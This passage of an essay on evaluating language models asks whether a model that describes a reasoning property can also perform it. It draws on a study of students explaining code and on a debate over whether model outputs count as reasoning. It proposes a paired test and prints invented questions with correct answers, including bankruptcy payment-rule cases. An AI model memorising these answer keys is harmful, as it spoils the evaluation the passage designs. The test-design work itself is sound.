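The fifth check is to pose a problem that requires the operation without naming it. For example, a club's members have each ranked three places for a day trip. The treasurer would compare the places two at a time by majority, and the secretary would award 2, 1 and 0 points by rank. The model is told that places sometimes become unavailable after the vote and asked which method the club should use. A model that writes like the first answer might reply that both methods have strengths and the club should blend them. Reasoning like the second answer's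 would show that losing an unpopular place can overturn the secretary's result but not the treasurer's comparisons of the remaining places.

This question still gives a hint by mentioning that places become unavailable. Without that hint, a model might sensibly recommend points because they are easy to explain, without making this kind of comparison. A model could therefore fail the check out of habit, or because it has a different view of what the club needs.

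Mikhelson proposes a way to separate these cases in student examinations. An examiner gives a general nudge, then a cue to the missing concept, then a narrow question about the point of failure, and finally the missing knowledge. Each hint reduces the credit, for instance to 80 per cent after the first. A model that finds the property after a nudge such as "Could a losing option matter?" evidently had more of the ability than one that needs the whole explanation.

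### Reciting code and stating its purpose

Programming teachers face the same problem when they ask students to explain code. *Explaining Code with a Purpose* (Denny, Prather and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise with 889 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. Each student read a short function and described it in ordinary language. A language model then wrote new code from the description alone, and a program tested whether the new code did the same thing as the original.

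One function went through a list of numbers and returned the position of the last zero, or −1 if there was none. These two explanations of it are invented:

- **Recital:** "Set x to −1. Go through the list from the start. Whenever the number is 0, set x to its position. At the end, return x."
- **Purpose:** "Find the position of the last zero in the list, or return −1 if there isn't one."

The researchers named every function "foo" so that students could not infer its purpose from the name. Two of the researchers sorted 1,600 explanations by SOLO level, with an extra category for direct recitation of the code. Their agreement on the explanations they both coded had a kappa of 0.79, so trained readers can make this distinction fairly consistently.

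Explanations that stated the function's purpose nearly always led to correct code, while those with misconceptions almost never did. Recitals and unconnected lists of points came in between, leading to correct code more often than not. A recital can succeed because the model only has to translate each line back into code. So the automatic test shows whether an explanation is complete enough to rebuild the function, but human coders still have to judge whether it is abstract.

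Changing the code would show the difference more directly. Suppose someone rewrites the function to start from the end of the list and stop at the first zero. The recital becomes false, but the statement of purpose is still true. It covers a case its writer never saw, as the second voting answer does with the cheeses.

Length was a poor guide to success. For a function that counted even numbers, the shortest successful explanation had seven words ("find how many numbers divisible by 2") and the longest had about 180. In a later class that limited explanations to about 250 characters, a larger share stated the purpose. But the students had practised for two more weeks by then, which Denny and colleagues point out could also explain the improvement.

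### A small paired test

Researchers could turn the five checks into a test that compares describing with performing. They would assemble, say, 20 pairs of systems, with a known property for each pair. The table gives invented questions for two ways of paying a bankrupt firm's creditors.

| Part | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | What does it mean for a payment rule to reward splitting a claim? | Someone who divides one claim into several receives more in total |
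| Performing: new case | A firm with £60 left owes Quill £30 and Marrow £90. One rule pays in proportion to the claims. The other pays the same amount on every claim, up to its full value. What does Marrow receive before and after splitting its claim into three claims of £30? | In proportion: £45 both times. Equal amounts: £30, then £45 |
| Performing: one premise changed | The same, but the firm has £120 left | £90 every time, because the firm can pay everyone in full |
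| Performing: operation not named | Creditors may register a debt as one claim or several. Which rule would you adopt, and what could go wrong with the other? | Equal amounts give creditors a reason to split their claims |

An answer to the last question should get full marks if it identifies the problem, whichever rule it recommends, because someone could reasonably choose equal payments to protect small creditors and then ban splitting. In some of the 20 pairs, the two systems should match on the property, so that a model can't score well by always reporting a difference.

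A pair counts as performed only if the answers to all three performing questions are right. Each question goes to the model in a separate query, because a description question about splitting would reveal what to look for in the other three. People remember earlier questions, so half of them should answer the description question first and the other half should answer it last.

A program can mark the sums. Two people mark the written answers, using yes-or-no criteria such as "states that equal payments reward splitting". In *Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs*, raters saw simulated answers labelled only with random identification numbers, and didn't know the intended stage or each other's ratings. The raters in this test also shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote an answer, or which description belongs to which performance.

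Yes-or-no criteria should also help raters agree, because finding a stated claim in a text is probably easier than inferring a stage from it. When three raters assigned Kegan stages to the answers of real people, their kappa was only 0.31. Kappa was 0.70 when people classified the rules behind visual puzzles, and 0.79 for code explanations. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differ and the 0.31 figure counts a half-stage disagreement the same as a two-stage one.

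The human group should answer the same questions in the same form. People should also explain their wrong answers, which they did not do in the study of visual puzzles. The group should include graduate students or others with relevant training, since very few undergraduates reached the metasystematic level on the four-story problem. If people who describe a property correctly fail the matching questions as often as a model does, the questions are probably difficult, and the model's gap is not unusual.

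Models differ so much in how much they write that comparisons need to control for length. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, reasoning models averaged 387 words per answer, general-purpose models 241 and coding models 198. A limit of 60 words of plain prose would hold people and models to the same length and format. It should apply only to the final answer, since models can lose accuracy when they can't write out their reasoning first. Researchers could then test whether raters reward length by padding some of the answers with a restatement of the question and checking whether new raters score the padded versions higher.

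The results should stay paired in the analysis. Suppose a model produces these:

| | Performed | Not performed |
|---|---|---|
| Described correctly | 12 | 6 |
| Not described correctly | 1 | 1 |

The model described 18 of the 20 pairs and performed 13, but its two scores disagree on 7 pairs. It described but could not perform 6 of them, which is evidence for a gap in the expected direction, and the seventh was the reverse. If both kinds of mismatch were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 1 would still occur one time in eight (2 × 8/2⁷ = 0.125), so 20 pairs can reveal only a large gap. Beger and colleagues used the same calculation, McNemar's test, on the image puzzles and found that the models' lead in stating rules over producing grids was far too large to be due to chance.

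### Whether describing is performing for a system that only writes

A language model produces only text, but a reader can still tell whether it has performed a comparison or only described one, just as an examiner can tell a solution from a definition in a written exam. The two are sometimes nearly the same, as when a model writes out a column addition and performs each step by stating it. But writing "I now compare the two systems" does not compare them. Performing the reasoning correctly means settling the case in question, which a description can fail to do even if it is true of that kind of reasoning in general. Everything in the first voting answer, for example, could be true without the reader knowing who wins.

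It is also disputed whether a correct performance should count as reasoning. Højer argued in November 2025 that it should not. Standard definitions describe reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way. On his account, a language model is a Markov process, so the probabilities of the next token depend only on the text currently in its context. Training adjusts those probabilities to match a body of text and does not enforce logical consistency. When a model's answers are consistent, they reflect regularities in the data, and Højer would call this "inference", in the statistical sense of prediction.

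The Markov description is accurate but excludes very little. It fits any computer with finite memory, including one running a proof checker, as long as the current state includes everything in that memory. The training objective doesn't settle the matter either, because a model might learn to follow a logical rule if doing so predicts the text well. Højer accepts that nobody knows whether language models can enforce logical structure in principle, though he cites evidence that they can't.

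He also refers to the principle that a rational person's decisions should not depend on how the options are worded. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who discussed this principle, showed that people's decisions often do depend on wording, so if reasoning required perfect invariance, people would not count as reasoning.

Kempt and Lavie take the opposite view in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (January 2026). They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that it can be purely a matter of behaviour. A reasoning model imitates a person thinking aloud, but it also uses what it has written to find the next step and sometimes to correct an earlier one. They point out that children also learn much of their reasoning by imitation, and that adults rely on shortcuts whose principles they don't understand.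 They concede that models' reasoning is brittle. It lacks common sense and any grounding in experience of the world, and one wrong step can spoil everything that follows.

Their evidence shows that imitation can solve problems, but not that the imitated words produce the solutions. Kempt and Lavie themselves cite an experiment in which a model needed either written reasoning or meaningless filler tokens, and did equally well with either. Højer cites a study in which invalid reasoning steps improved results on some tasks. In such cases the text reads like a description of reasoning, but the performance depends on something else, which is a further reason to score the text and the performance separately.

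The two papers disagree mainly about whether to use the word "reasoning". If a model passed every part of the paired test, whatever names were used and whichever premise was changed, Kempt and Lavie would call that reasoning. Højer could still call it a stable set of regularities, since he writes that measures of invariance would only illustrate stability. But neither view supports the objection that describing higher-order reasoning is the same as performing it. Højer's two conditions concern what a model concludes from particular premises, and a general definition does not test that. On Kempt and Lavie's account, simulated reasoning counts as reasoning because it solves problems or produces new information, and the first voting answer does neither.
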